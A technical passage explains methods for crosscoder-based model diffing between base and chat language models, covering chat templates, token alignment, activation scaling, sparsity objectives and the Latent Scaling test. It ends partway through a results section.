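The replication code uses plain labels instead of the official Gemma template, which its developers found often broke the base model. They suspected, though, that some chat concepts fire mostly on the template's special tokens. A crosscoder trained on plain labels can still learn something about turns. One of the replication's chat-only latents appears to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply. Minder and colleagues kept the template.

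Each activation pair should come from the same token in the same text, so the chat template shouldn't be applied only to the chat model, even though this would give each model the input that suits it. The extra template tokens shift the text, so position 50 in the chat model's input is a different word from position 50 in the base model's. Realigning the words solves only part of the problem, because the chat model's activation for each word still depends on template tokens that are missing from the base model's input. The crosscoder therefore can't separate differences between the prompts from differences between the models.

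If the base model read the text without the template tokens, it would have no activations to pair with the chat model's at those positions. Leaving those positions out would discard the ones that seem to carry much of the chat behavior. Using a vector of zeros for the base model would be worse, because every concept found there would then look chat-only by construction.

### Matching tokens across tokenizers

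A base model and its fine-tune usually share a tokenizer, so when both receive the same text, it is enough to check that the two sequences of token IDs are identical. The check can fail if fine-tuning added the chat template's markers to the vocabulary. The chat tokenizer then treats each marker as one token, while the base tokenizer splits it into several, which shifts the position of every later token.

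Models with different tokenizers need a matching procedure. The one by Jiralerspong and Bricken moves through both token sequences together and compares the text that the tokens stand for:

1. Skip whitespace and special tokens in both sequences.
2. If the next token in each sequence stands for the same text, keep the two activations as a pair.
3. If not, extend the side with the shorter text by one token, and repeat until the texts match.
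4. From each matched stretch of tokens, keep only the activation of the last one.

For example, one tokenizer may encode "1989" as a single token where another splits it into "198" and "9". The procedure matches "1989" to both pieces, then pairs its activation with the activation for "9". It uses the last token because that token can attend to everything before it, so its activation may represent the whole span.

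Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on 1,000 texts for each of two model pairs and fully aligned 992 texts for one pair and 991 for the other. Seven of the failures for each pair were conversations, and most failures involved unusual characters such as curly quotation marks and emoji. When the procedure cannot find a match, it keeps what it has aligned so far and drops the rest of the text, so the small amount of data lost is mainly chat.

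The first step matters more for chat comparisons. Because the procedure skips special tokens, it would remove most of the template from the training data, even when both models had received it as input. Anyone reusing the code to compare a base model with its fine-tune should turn that step off or add a rule that pairs corresponding markers.

### When the base model cannot read the template

*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes what can go wrong. The paper studies a model that generates text by diffusion instead of one token at a time, but the problem with turn markers is the same. The 8-billion-parameter base model had no usable signal on these markers, so it could not identify where the user's turn ended and repeatedly wrote out the role labels as plain text. The researchers also transferred post-training weights from another model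 into this base. The resulting model got stuck in loops on 12 of 20 instruction-following prompts with the official template, but on only one with the format used by the model that supplied the weights.

A crosscoder trains on the base model's activations and doesn't need it to generate text, so the concern with template tokens is their effect on those activations. A template token that the base model never learned may produce an arbitrary vector, and later tokens can pick up traces of it through attention. The crosscoder then has to use latents to represent these effects or leave them in the reconstruction error. Either way, some of the measured difference between the models comes from an unfamiliar token and is weak evidence of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

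Minder and colleagues had a related problem with the Llama 3 models, where some template tokens have very different embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first block). They kept the template's structure but replaced these tokens. Two line breaks replaced the marker that opens a role header, and four hash signs replaced both the marker that closes the header and the one that ends a turn. Each replacement is a single token, so the number and order of tokens did not change.

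With these substitutions, both models process tokens they were trained on, but the chat model no longer receives its exact template, which may weaken some of its chat behavior. The BatchTopK crosscoders had 17 chat-only latents for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 97 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 134 for Gemma. The substitutions could partly explain the lower Llama counts, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

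### What the template tokens hold

The best evidence for keeping the template comes from the Gemma crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with BatchTopK. Of its 134 chat-only latents, 40% fire mainly on template tokens. These also tend to be the more convincing examples of chat-only latents, since most of the latents that scored lowest on the tests for presence in the base model fire mainly on the template.

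This may simply be because the base model has no use for the markers, in which case almost anything the chat model represents there will look chat-only, including the fact that a turn has ended. But at least some of these latents depend on what the user wrote. One of them, with 93% of its activations on template tokens, responds to requests for detail. Its peak activation was 82 when the user asked for a detailed apple cake recipe, 20 for a "super short" recipe and zero for a single sentence. The chat model seems to use the markers after a message to store conclusions about the message.

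Other latents fire mostly on the words of the conversation. A latent that detects false statements by the user has only 16% of its activations on template tokens, compared with 48% for a similar latent for incorrect information. Training without the template would probably keep the first latent and weaken the second. A crosscoder trained on plain labels may therefore still find many of the topics relevant to a chat model but miss the conclusions the model computes about them at the end of the turn.

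Minder and colleagues also used their patching test at block 13 to see whether the template positions affect the output. They gave the chat model's upper blocks hybrid activations, with the chat model's vectors at template tokens and the base model's vectors everywhere else. The KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens they scored. They left out the first response token because the hybrid predicts it directly from an unaltered chat activation, so its prediction would match the chat model's almost exactly.

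Interpreting these figures requires the divergence with base activations at every position. Minder and colleagues plot this baseline without giving its value, but we can estimate it from their text. Template patching did as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the candidate latents, or slightly better. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding that half reduced the divergence on the first nine tokens by 50%. The baseline for those tokens must therefore be around 1.0 or a little higher, and the template positions account for about half of it. Over full responses the baseline was less than a third as high, so by this estimate a value of 0.239 is a reduction of a third at most.

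This is a large effect for a handful of tokens, and it is concentrated at the start of the reply, which largely determines whether the model helps, refuses or asks a question. It does not show that the markers matter by themselves, because by block 13 attention has already carried information from the user's message into the marker positions, and the patch includes all of it. Minder and colleagues cite work by Chak Tou Leong and others that fits this reading, in which refusals depend on information gathered in the template region.

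### Why the latent counts do not settle it

The replication crosscoder, trained without the official template, has 265 chat-only latents out of 16,384, or 1.6%. The L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the template has 3,176 out of 73,728, or 4.3%. Both compare the same two models at the same layer, and Minder and colleagues suggest the template could explain part of the gap.

The two runs differ in too many other ways to show how large that part is. Their dictionaries differ in width by a factor of 4.5, and they used different web text, penalty strengths and initial decoder lengths. The replication also allowed about 80 active latents per token, compared with about 100 in the other run. Changing the sparsity objective alone can change the count by far more than the gap in question. On the same data and with the same template, Minder and colleagues got 3,176 chat-only latents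 with L1 and 134 with BatchTopK. By their own tests, about two thirds of the 3,176 were falsely identified as chat-only.

A fair test would train two otherwise identical crosscoders on the same conversations, one with plain labels and one with the official template. A small dictionary would be enough. Until someone reports such a test, the evidence for using the template is limited to where the latents fire and the patching result, both from a model with 2 billion parameters. Newer base models may have seen chat formatting during pre-training, which would make the template safer to use but could also mean that fewer chat-only latents fire on the markers.

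### Choosing a format for a new pair of models

Using the official template in both models is the best default if the base model handles it well. You can check this by running a few hundred conversations through the base model twice, once with plain labels and once with the template, and comparing the average next-token loss on the words of the messages, excluding the markers. You can also compare the lengths of the base model's activations at the markers with those at ordinary tokens. (Most pipelines already drop the first token of each text because its activation is an outlier.) If the loss rises sharply with the template or the markers have extreme activations, single-token replacements like those for Llama are the next thing to try. The chat model should still answer, refuse and describe itself normally with the replacements. If it doesn't, plain labels are no worse and are simpler.

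Storing a flag with every activation pair to record whether it came from web text, message text or a template token lets you compute the FVE separately for each kind. A much lower FVE for the base model at template tokens suggests that it cannot interpret the markers. The flags also show what share of each latent's activations occur on template tokens. A latent that fires on a marker with the same strength regardless of the message probably represents the marker itself and should not count as a finding about chat behavior.

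## Putting the two models' activations on one scale

A crosscoder fits both models with a single loss. If one model's activation vectors are typically longer, training favors reconstructing that model's activations, and the relative decoder norm shifts toward that model. Fine-tuning can lengthen activations, so their lengths need checking even for a base model and its chat version.

### What a difference in scale does

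Let $V$ be the total variance of a model's activations. From the definition of the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the average reconstruction loss is

$$L = V^{\text{base}}\left(1 - \text{FVE}^{\text{base}}\right) + V^{\text{chat}}\left(1 - \text{FVE}^{\text{chat}}\right)$$

If the chat model's activations are 1.2 times as large as the base model's, their variance is 1.44 times as large. A percentage point of FVE then counts 1.44 times as much in the reconstruction loss for the chat model as for the base model.

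Suppose fine-tuning multiplied every activation by $s$ and changed nothing else. Each latent has one activation strength for both decoders, so its chat vector would have to be $s$ times as long as its base vector. The relative decoder norm would then be $1 - 1/(2s)$ in the form that Minder and colleagues use, or $s/(1+s)$ as a simple share.

| Chat activations relative to base | Weight of chat variance in the loss | Shared latent, scaled by the larger norm | Shared latent, simple share |
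|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

At 1.25, a perfectly shared latent is at the upper edge of the 0.4 to 0.6 band for shared latents. Any larger difference would push it out of the band, even though the concept is the same in both models.

As a control, Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoder variant on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The latents that were free to differ between the copies had simple shares between 0.492 and 0.506, so their two decoder vectors differed in length by about 3% at most. Training noise could therefore explain little of the shift in a histogram that peaks at 0.55, which points to a real difference in scale.

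Gemma 2 2B has such a difference. Minder and colleagues report that the chat model's longer activations shift their whole histogram to the right. They don't give the ratio, and they don't mention rescaling in their training details.

The chat-only count is sensitive to the relative scale of the two models' activations. The highest score among the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder is 0.953, the 50th is 0.917 and the 122nd is 0.902, so most are only just above the 0.9 cut-off. If the chat model's activations were 1.2 times as large as the base model's, correcting for that would be like raising the cut-off to 0.917, and only about 50 latents would keep the label. The latent for requests for detail, at 0.907, would lose it. This estimate is rough, because the true ratio is unknown and a crosscoder trained on rescaled activations would learn somewhat different latents, but it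 is a good reason not to read much into the exact count.

### The options for scaling

| Treatment | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | original units and any amplification by fine-tuning | nothing, so the model with longer vectors has more weight |
| One common factor for both models | the ratio between the models | only the original units |
| A separate factor for each model | directions, and relative strengths within each model | the overall difference in size, whether meaningful or not |
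| Subtracting each model's mean vector | all variation between tokens | any constant shift that fine-tuning added to every token |
| Whitening each model separately | which tokens differ from which | differences in strength along every direction |

Scaling both models' activations by a common factor makes training settings easier to reuse, though it doesn't balance the models. Reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations' scale, while an L1 penalty grows in proportion to it, so a penalty coefficient tuned at one scale is wrong at another. The best initial decoder norm also depends on the scale.

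Separate factors do balance the models. Lindsey and colleagues normalized each layer separately in their 18-layer crosscoder so that every layer would contribute comparably to the loss, but they don't mention scaling in their account of the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison. Jiralerspong and Bricken give an explicit rule for two models. They scale the median activation norm to $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the lengths of the two models' activation vectors. Applied to each model $m$, the factor is

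$$s_m = \frac{\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}}{\text{median}_t\,\|x_t^m\|}$$

For the pair with vectors of length 4,096 and 2,880, the target is about 59. A base model and its fine-tune have the same vector length $d$, so their target is $\sqrt{d}$, or 48 for Gemma 2 2B. Giving both models the same target balances them, whatever the target's value.

However, separate scaling factors also hide real amplification. If fine-tuning made most concepts 1.2 times as strong but left one unchanged, the unchanged concept would score 0.42 after separate scaling, as if fine-tuning had weakened it.

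How much this matters depends on what the amplification does in the model. Transformer blocks normally rescale the residual stream to a standard length before using it, so lengthening the whole stream by 20% would barely change the next block's input. But each later block's output would have less effect, because the block adds it to a longer vector. A uniform change in length is therefore mostly, but not entirely, a nuisance. Separate factors are the better default for training, as long as the results include the ratio $s_{\text{base}}/s_{\text{chat}}$, which records the overall amplification that the scaling removed.

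Subtracting the mean matters less for reconstruction, because the decoder's constant offset can learn it anyway, but it does affect the choice of scaling factor. If you center each model's activations and divide them by their root-mean-square norm, both variances in the loss become 1 and the two FVEs count exactly equally. Median scaling achieves this only approximately. Comparing the two mean vectors before discarding them would reveal any shift that fine-tuning applied to every token, which no latent would show.

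The median is useful here because a few extreme vectors hardly change it. Suppose two models' activations match on 99% of tokens, but on the other 1% the base vectors are 5 times the normal length and the chat vectors 10 times. The medians are equal, while the root-mean-square norms differ by a factor of 1.27. Dividing by the root-mean-square norms would shrink the chat model's ordinary activations too much, and a perfectly shared latent would score 0.39, just outside the shared band on the base model's side. The plain mean has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

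Researchers who want to translate activations between models sometimes normalize more aggressively. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) standardizes every coordinate and then whitens the result, which makes the variance roughly equal in all directions. This is too aggressive for model diffing because if fine-tuning doubled the strength of one concept, whitening each model separately would remove much of the evidence of that change.

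### First tokens and other extreme vectors

In many language models, the vector at the first token is far longer than the rest. Researchers call the huge values that cause this "massive activations" and link them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. At the same relative error, a vector ten times the usual length has a hundred times the squared error. One such vector would account for about 9% of the loss in a 1,024-token sequence and about 44% in a 128-token sequence.

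Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much dropping the first token helps in the middle layers of several models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They used the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most. A share near 100% means a few extreme values dominate.

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
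|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position solves the problem for GPT-2 and Llama but does almost nothing for Pythia and Qwen, which have extreme vectors at other positions too. In Gemma, the extreme vectors seem to come from the start-of-text token. Padding can move this token away from the first position, so finding it by its ID is safer than finding it by position. Dropping all special tokens would also work on plain text, but in a chat comparison it would discard the template tokens, where many of the chat-only latents fire.

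The start-of-text token should still be in the input. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without it, the first principal component still accounted for 91% of the variance, even after they dropped the first position.

Filtering by length can remove extreme vectors wherever they occur, but published thresholds differ widely. Jiralerspong and Bricken exclude from the loss any vector more than twice as long as the batch median. They found this particularly important for Qwen, whose activations reached ten times the median, especially at the first token. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains a related kind of dictionary, drops only activations longer than 20 times the batch mean, almost all of which come from first tokens.

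A threshold of twice the median is strict enough to remove some meaningful tokens, so it is worth counting how many template tokens it removes before using it for a chat comparison. If either vector in a pair exceeds the threshold, it makes sense to drop the whole pair, since otherwise the token would train only one of the decoders. Dropping the pair before encoding is better than leaving it out of the loss, because under BatchTopK a few very long vectors could otherwise take up many of the batch's active latents and leave fewer for ordinary tokens.

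Filtering out high-norm activations leaves the dictionary unable to reconstruct them. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after removing vectors with norms above ten times the median. On ordinary Gemma tokens, these SAEs did slightly better than SAEs trained the standard way, but on all tokens their squared error was more than six times the total variance, far worse than guessing the mean. An evaluation that puts reconstructions back into the model should therefore leave the original activations in place at the filtered positions.

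### When one direction dominates

Even a good choice of factors cannot fix a distribution in which one direction holds most of the variance. If PC1 has a share $w$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is

$$1 - \text{FVE}_{\text{outside PC1}} \approx \frac{1 - \text{FVE}}{1 - w}$$

If $w$ is 95%, an FVE of 99% leaves 20% of the remaining 5% of the variance unexplained. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

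They also found that SAEs reconstruct PC1 from a different set of latents in each training run. Under TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per token, many combinations of partly aligned latents can reconstruct PC1 equally well. These latents then dominate importance rankings, even though the random seed largely determines which ones a run learns.

To test whether crosscoders have the same problem, Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B:

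- two identical copies of the layer 12 activations
- the same two copies, with the PC1 component doubled in one
- activations from layers 12 and 16
- layer 12 activations from training step 71,000 and from the final model

Each crosscoder had 8,192 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on about 3 million tokens. The researchers centered the inputs and divided them by their root-mean-square norm. They compared one shared scale for the outputs with a separate scale for each activation set. They also tried a "bypass", which removes the first principal component (PC1) from each set before training and adds it back to the reconstruction.

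Each version was run with three seeds, and latents were ranked by how much the reconstruction error rose without them. The table shows how many of the top 50 latents had a close match in another seed's dictionary, meaning a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

| Activation pair | Matched, one output scale | Matched, separate scales | Matched, PC1 bypass | Variance outside PC1 left unexplained: one scale, then bypass |
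|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 2.7% | 2.0% | 91.3% | 36.6%, 27.5% |
| PC1 doubled in one copy | 3.7% | 2.0% | 83.0% | 44.5%, 30.5% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 93.0% | 35.0%, 27.4% |
| Step 71,000 and final model | 2.7% | 2.0% | 93.0% | 35.6%, 28.3% |

Removing PC1 made most of the top latents reproducible and cut the error elsewhere by 21% to 31%. Removing a random direction instead made no useful difference to reproducibility, and neither did using separate scales.

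This is strong evidence that a dominant direction can spoil a crosscoder, but none of the pairs compares a base model with a chat model. The effect on lists of chat-only latents is also unclear. With one output scale, 60% to 73% of all latents in the dictionary had a match, and the bypass barely changed that. A reviewer who ranks latents by relative decoder norm may never look at the unstable ones. The study could not test whether latents exclusive to one side are stable, because the TopK crosscoders had none at cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 on the simple share in original units.

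Whether to use a bypass depends on how much of the variance PC1 holds after you drop the start-of-text token. In the SAE experiments, the most important latents were less reproducible than average in every model where PC1 held at least 93% of the variance. The two Gemma models, at 70% and 78%, did not have this problem. A bypass is therefore worth trying for a pair like Qwen-2.5-7B and its fine-tune, and probably unnecessary for Gemma 2 2B. With a bypass, the crosscoder can no longer detect a change along PC1, but you can check for one by comparing the two models' PC1 directions and, token by token, the size of the components removed.

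### Converting back to original units

Suppose the crosscoder trained on $s_m(x^m - \mu^m)$, where $\mu^m$ is the mean vector of model $m$. Its reconstruction in the model's own units is

$$\hat{x}^m = \mu^m + \frac{1}{s_m}\left(\sum_j f_j\, d_j^m + b^{\text{dec},m}\right)$$

The decoder vector in original units is therefore $d_j^m / s_m$. The relative decoder norm computed from these vectors includes the overall amplification that scaling removed, while the norm computed from the unconverted vectors shows each latent's change relative to the rest of the model. Both are useful, but a cut-off chosen for one should not be applied to the other. Each model's FVE is the same in both units because $s_m$ cancels.

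Steering requires the decoder vector to be converted back to the model's original scale. Minder and colleagues add the chat decoder vector directly to the chat model's activations, multiplied by the latent's maximum activation and a chosen intensity. If the crosscoder was trained on scaled activations, the same code would steer at the wrong strength. For example, if a model's median norm is 240 and the target is 48, then $s_m$ is 0.2 and the vector must be multiplied by 5. Without this step, a latent that controls the behavior might appear to have no effect.

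Adding the mean back to a steering vector would introduce a large, unrelated shift, because the vector is a change to an activation rather than a complete activation. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) multiplies its outputs by the standard deviation and adds back the mean before using them inside the target model, which is right because those outputs are complete activations.

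You can build the scaling into the crosscoder's weights so that it accepts raw activations. To do this, you multiply each encoder vector $e_j^m$ by $s_m$, subtract $\sum_m s_m\, e_j^m \cdot \mu^m$ from the encoder offset $b_j$, divide the decoder vectors and offsets by $s_m$, and add $\mu^m$ to each decoder offset. The version of BatchTopK that Minder and colleagues use ranks latents by activation times the summed decoder norms. Those norms have to stay in training units, or the converted crosscoder will select different latents than the original did.

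## The sparsity objective: L1 penalty or BatchTopK

The choice between an L1 penalty and BatchTopK affects which latents appear chat-only. The L1 penalty penalizes each active latent in proportion to its activation and the lengths of its decoder vectors, while BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active without penalizing their size. When Minder and colleagues compared the two on Gemma 2 2B, about two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents falsely appeared chat-only, compared with only one latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

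### The two objectives

The L1 loss for one activation pair is

$$L_{\text{L1}} = \|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

and training minimizes its average over tokens. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls sparsity only indirectly. Raising it lowers L0, but finding the value that gives a particular L0 takes trial runs.

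BatchTopK drops the penalty and uses the same quantity as a score. On token $t$, latent $j$ has the score

$$v_j(t) = f_j(t)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

For a batch of $n$ tokens, training keeps the activations with the $n \times k$ highest scores across all tokens and latents and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error plus a small term that helps revive dead latents.

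Suppose a batch has two tokens and $k = 2$, so that training keeps the four highest-scoring activations. If the scores are 9, 7, 5 and 1 on the first token and 3, 2 and 0.5 on the second, it keeps 9, 7, 5 and 3. The first token then has three active latents and the second has one, for an average of two. A complicated token can therefore use more latents than a simple one.

After training, the same rule would make a token's active latents depend on which other tokens were in the batch. Minder and colleagues therefore use a fixed threshold at inference, equal to the average, over training batches, of the lowest score kept (3 in the example). A latent is active whenever its score exceeds the threshold. L0 should then be close to $k$ on text like the training text, but it can differ on other text, so it is worth measuring there too.

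The score should include the decoder lengths for the same reason the penalty does. Without them, training could raise a latent's score just by rescaling its encoder and decoder. Kassem and colleagues select latents using the averaged encoder outputs alone, so their scores are comparable between latents only if something else keeps the decoder lengths similar.

### Summed lengths and joined lengths

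The L1 penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. One could instead join the vectors end to end and take the length of the result. With $c$ for the chat length and $b$ for the base length, the two options are

$$c + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{c^2 + b^2}$$

The sum and the joined length differ most when one vector is short. The slope of the sum with respect to the base length $b$ is always 1, so the penalty pushes equally hard on short and long base vectors. The slope of the joined length is $b/\sqrt{c^2+b^2}$, where $c$ is the chat length. With $c = 1$, this slope is 0.45 at $b = 0.5$, about 0.10 at $b = 0.1$, and about 0.01 at $b = 0.01$. The push fades as the base vector shrinks, so it never drives the vector all the way to zero.

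Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum of the decoder norms, but note that the norm of the concatenated decoder vectors gives a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and L0. They suggest the concatenated norm for work where model-specific latents are unimportant. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also report that the sum encourages model-specific latents and that the concatenated norm does not produce them.

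Delisle and Tan tested this on their four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. With the joined length, no latent was exclusive to one side at any of three penalty strengths. With the sum, exclusive latents appeared in the two pairs whose activations actually differed. At the strongest penalty, which gave an L0 of 63, about 1.1% of latents were exclusive to layer 16 and 0.02% to layer 12 in one pair, while in the other 0.10% were exclusive to the earlier training checkpoint and 0.02% to the final model. The weakest penalty raised the shares to as much as 21%, but left more than 2,400 latents active per token, too many for a readable dictionary. These figures come from one seed, and none of the pairs compares a base model with its fine-tune.

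The form of the penalty is easy to overlook in someone else's code. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which compares two dictionary designs on backdoored models, trains a crosscoder on the two activations joined end to end and penalizes the sum of the $f_j$ without any decoder lengths. If the code also fixes each joined decoder vector at length 1, this is the joined-length penalty, which does not specifically encourage exclusive latents. If nothing fixes the length, training can lower the penalty by shrinking the $f_j$ and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) points out for SAEs that this need not change the number of active latents. A lack of chat-only latents in such a crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that the two models are alike.

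### Complete shrinkage

The constant push toward zero can erase a contribution that the base model really has. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 5 to the chat model's activation and one of length 2 to the base model's, and no other latent overlaps with it. The true relative decoder norm is 0.80, which is below the chat-only band. If the crosscoder's latent contributes vectors of length $C$ and $B$ in the right directions, its part of the L1 loss is

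$$(5 - C)^2 + (2 - B)^2 + \lambda (C + B)$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $C = 5 - \lambda/2$ and $B = 2 - \lambda/2$, where neither value can go below zero. The penalty subtracts the same amount from each contribution, regardless of their size, until it reaches zero. With $\lambda = 4$, the chat contribution falls from 5 to 3 and the base contribution from 2 to 0. Keeping the whole base contribution would add 8 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only 4 to the squared error.

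| Objective | Chat contribution | Base contribution | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| L1, summed lengths | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| L1, joined length | 3.14 | 1.26 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK, if it selects the latent | 5 | 2 | 0.80 |

Penalizing the joined length of the two decoder vectors also shrinks the latent, but it scales the latent's contributions to the two reconstructions by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so the best decoder vectors for a latent it keeps are the ones that best fit the activations.

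The example assumes that the concept has the same strength on every token. If the strength varies, the amount subtracted depends on the latent's typical activation, but a sufficiently weak base vector still goes to zero. The missing base contribution then appears in the reconstruction error, where a test can look for it.

### Latent decoupling

Complete shrinkage affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. The other fault, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models.

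If both models represent a concept with a vector of length 4, a crosscoder can capture it with one shared latent that has an activation of 4 and two decoder vectors of length 1. It can also produce the same reconstructions with two exclusive latents, one for each model, that always fire together.

| Dictionary | Summed-length penalty, divided by λ | Joined-length penalty, divided by λ | Active latents |
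|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 4 × (1 + 1) = 8 | 4 × √2 = 5.66 | 1 |
| A chat-only and a base-only latent | 4 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 |

With the summed L1 penalty, the loss is the same whether the crosscoder represents a concept found in both models with one shared latent or with two model-specific latents, so the objective doesn't favor the shared latent. BatchTopK discourages splitting the concept because it limits the number of active latents, and the second latent takes a place that could have gone to another latent that reduces the error.

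A tie does not necessarily lead training to split every shared concept. In Delisle and Tan's experiment, two copies of the same activations produced no exclusive latents, even with the summed penalty. Splitting seems to start only when the models differ in some way.

Such a difference is likely after fine-tuning, because the two models may use a concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. Suppose both models represent a concept on 60 tokens, the chat model alone represents it on another 20, and the base model alone represents it on a further 20. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for the 60 tokens and an exclusive latent for each group of 20. The L1 loss is the same if the crosscoder instead learns only two latents, one chat-only and one base-only, each active on 80 tokens.

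| Dictionary | Latents needed | Summed-length penalty, divided by λ | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 60 × 8 + 20 × 4 + 20 × 4 = 640 | 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | 80 × 4 + 80 × 4 = 640 | 160 |

BatchTopK favors the three-latent version when the dictionary has room, because that version needs 60 fewer activations. The two-latent version uses one fewer dictionary entry, so BatchTopK may favor it when space is short. Its chat-only latent is misleading, because the base model also represents the concept on three quarters of the tokens where that latent fires.

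Minder and colleagues looked for split concepts in their L1 crosscoder by comparing the chat vectors of chat-only latents with the base vectors of base-only latents, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that both models have the concept but use it differently. In others, the contexts overlapped substantially, as latent decoupling would predict. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs.

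These pairs involve only about 3% of the 3,176 chat-only latents, so searching for twins finds only a small part of the problem. The base model's version of a concept may instead be spread over several latents, none of which closely resembles the chat-only latent.

### Latent Scaling

Latent Scaling, the test that Minder and colleagues developed, detects both faults without having to find a twin. It takes a chat-only latent's activations and chat decoder vector and asks what multiple of them best fits the base model's activations:

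$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_t \left\|\beta\, f_j(t)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x_t^{\text{base}}\right\|^2$$

This is least squares with a single unknown. Expanding the square and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x_t^{\text{base}}}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_t f_j(t)^2}$$

Repeating the fit on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 if the concept is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both.

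If the concept has the same strength wherever it occurs, $\beta$ equals that strength times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. The merged chat-only latent from the last example fires on 80 tokens, and the base model has the concept on 60 of them, so its ratio is 60/80 = 0.75 even though its base decoder vector is zero.

To tell the two faults apart, Minder and colleagues repeat the fits on different targets:

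- The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, uses each model's reconstructed activations. A high value points to latent decoupling, because other latents are already rebuilding the concept in the base model.
- The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, uses what is left of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high value points to complete shrinkage, because the base activations contain the concept but no latent rebuilds it.

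As an example, suppose a latent has a chat decoder vector of length 1 and fires on two tokens, with strengths 4 and 2. The chat model contains the concept at exactly those strengths, so every fit for the chat model gives $\beta = 1$. The table shows how much of the concept lies along the same direction in the base model.

| Case | In the base activations | Rebuilt by other base latents | Left over | $\nu^r$ | $\nu^\varepsilon$ |
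|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-specific | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 3 and 1.5 | 3 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 3 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

The value of 0.75 comes from (4 × 3 + 2 × 1.5) / (4² + 2²) = 15/20.

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. The limits are above zero because directions overlap in superposition, so even a concept new to the chat model will correlate somewhat with directions in the base model. As a check, they measured how much each scaled latent reduced the squared error in each model. The ratio of these reductions closely followed $\nu$.

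The printed formula for the test's error target adds the decoder's constant offset where the definition requires subtracting it. Centering the activations is safer, because a large mean vector with a component along $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ would add to both fits and pull the ratio toward 1. Minder and colleagues discard latents with a negative $\beta^{\text{base}}$, which affected 47 fits for the L1 crosscoder and none for the BatchTopK one.

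The test measures only along the chat model's decoder direction. If the base model represents the same concept in a different direction, the ratio can be near zero and the latent will wrongly appear chat-specific.

### Results on five model pairs

On Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios that overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, a sign of latent decoupling. They also had error ratios of up to about 0.5, a sign of complete shrinkage. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of shared latents, and their error ratios were close to zero.

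Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models and on the medical and reasoning fine-tunes. They counted a fine-tune-only latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

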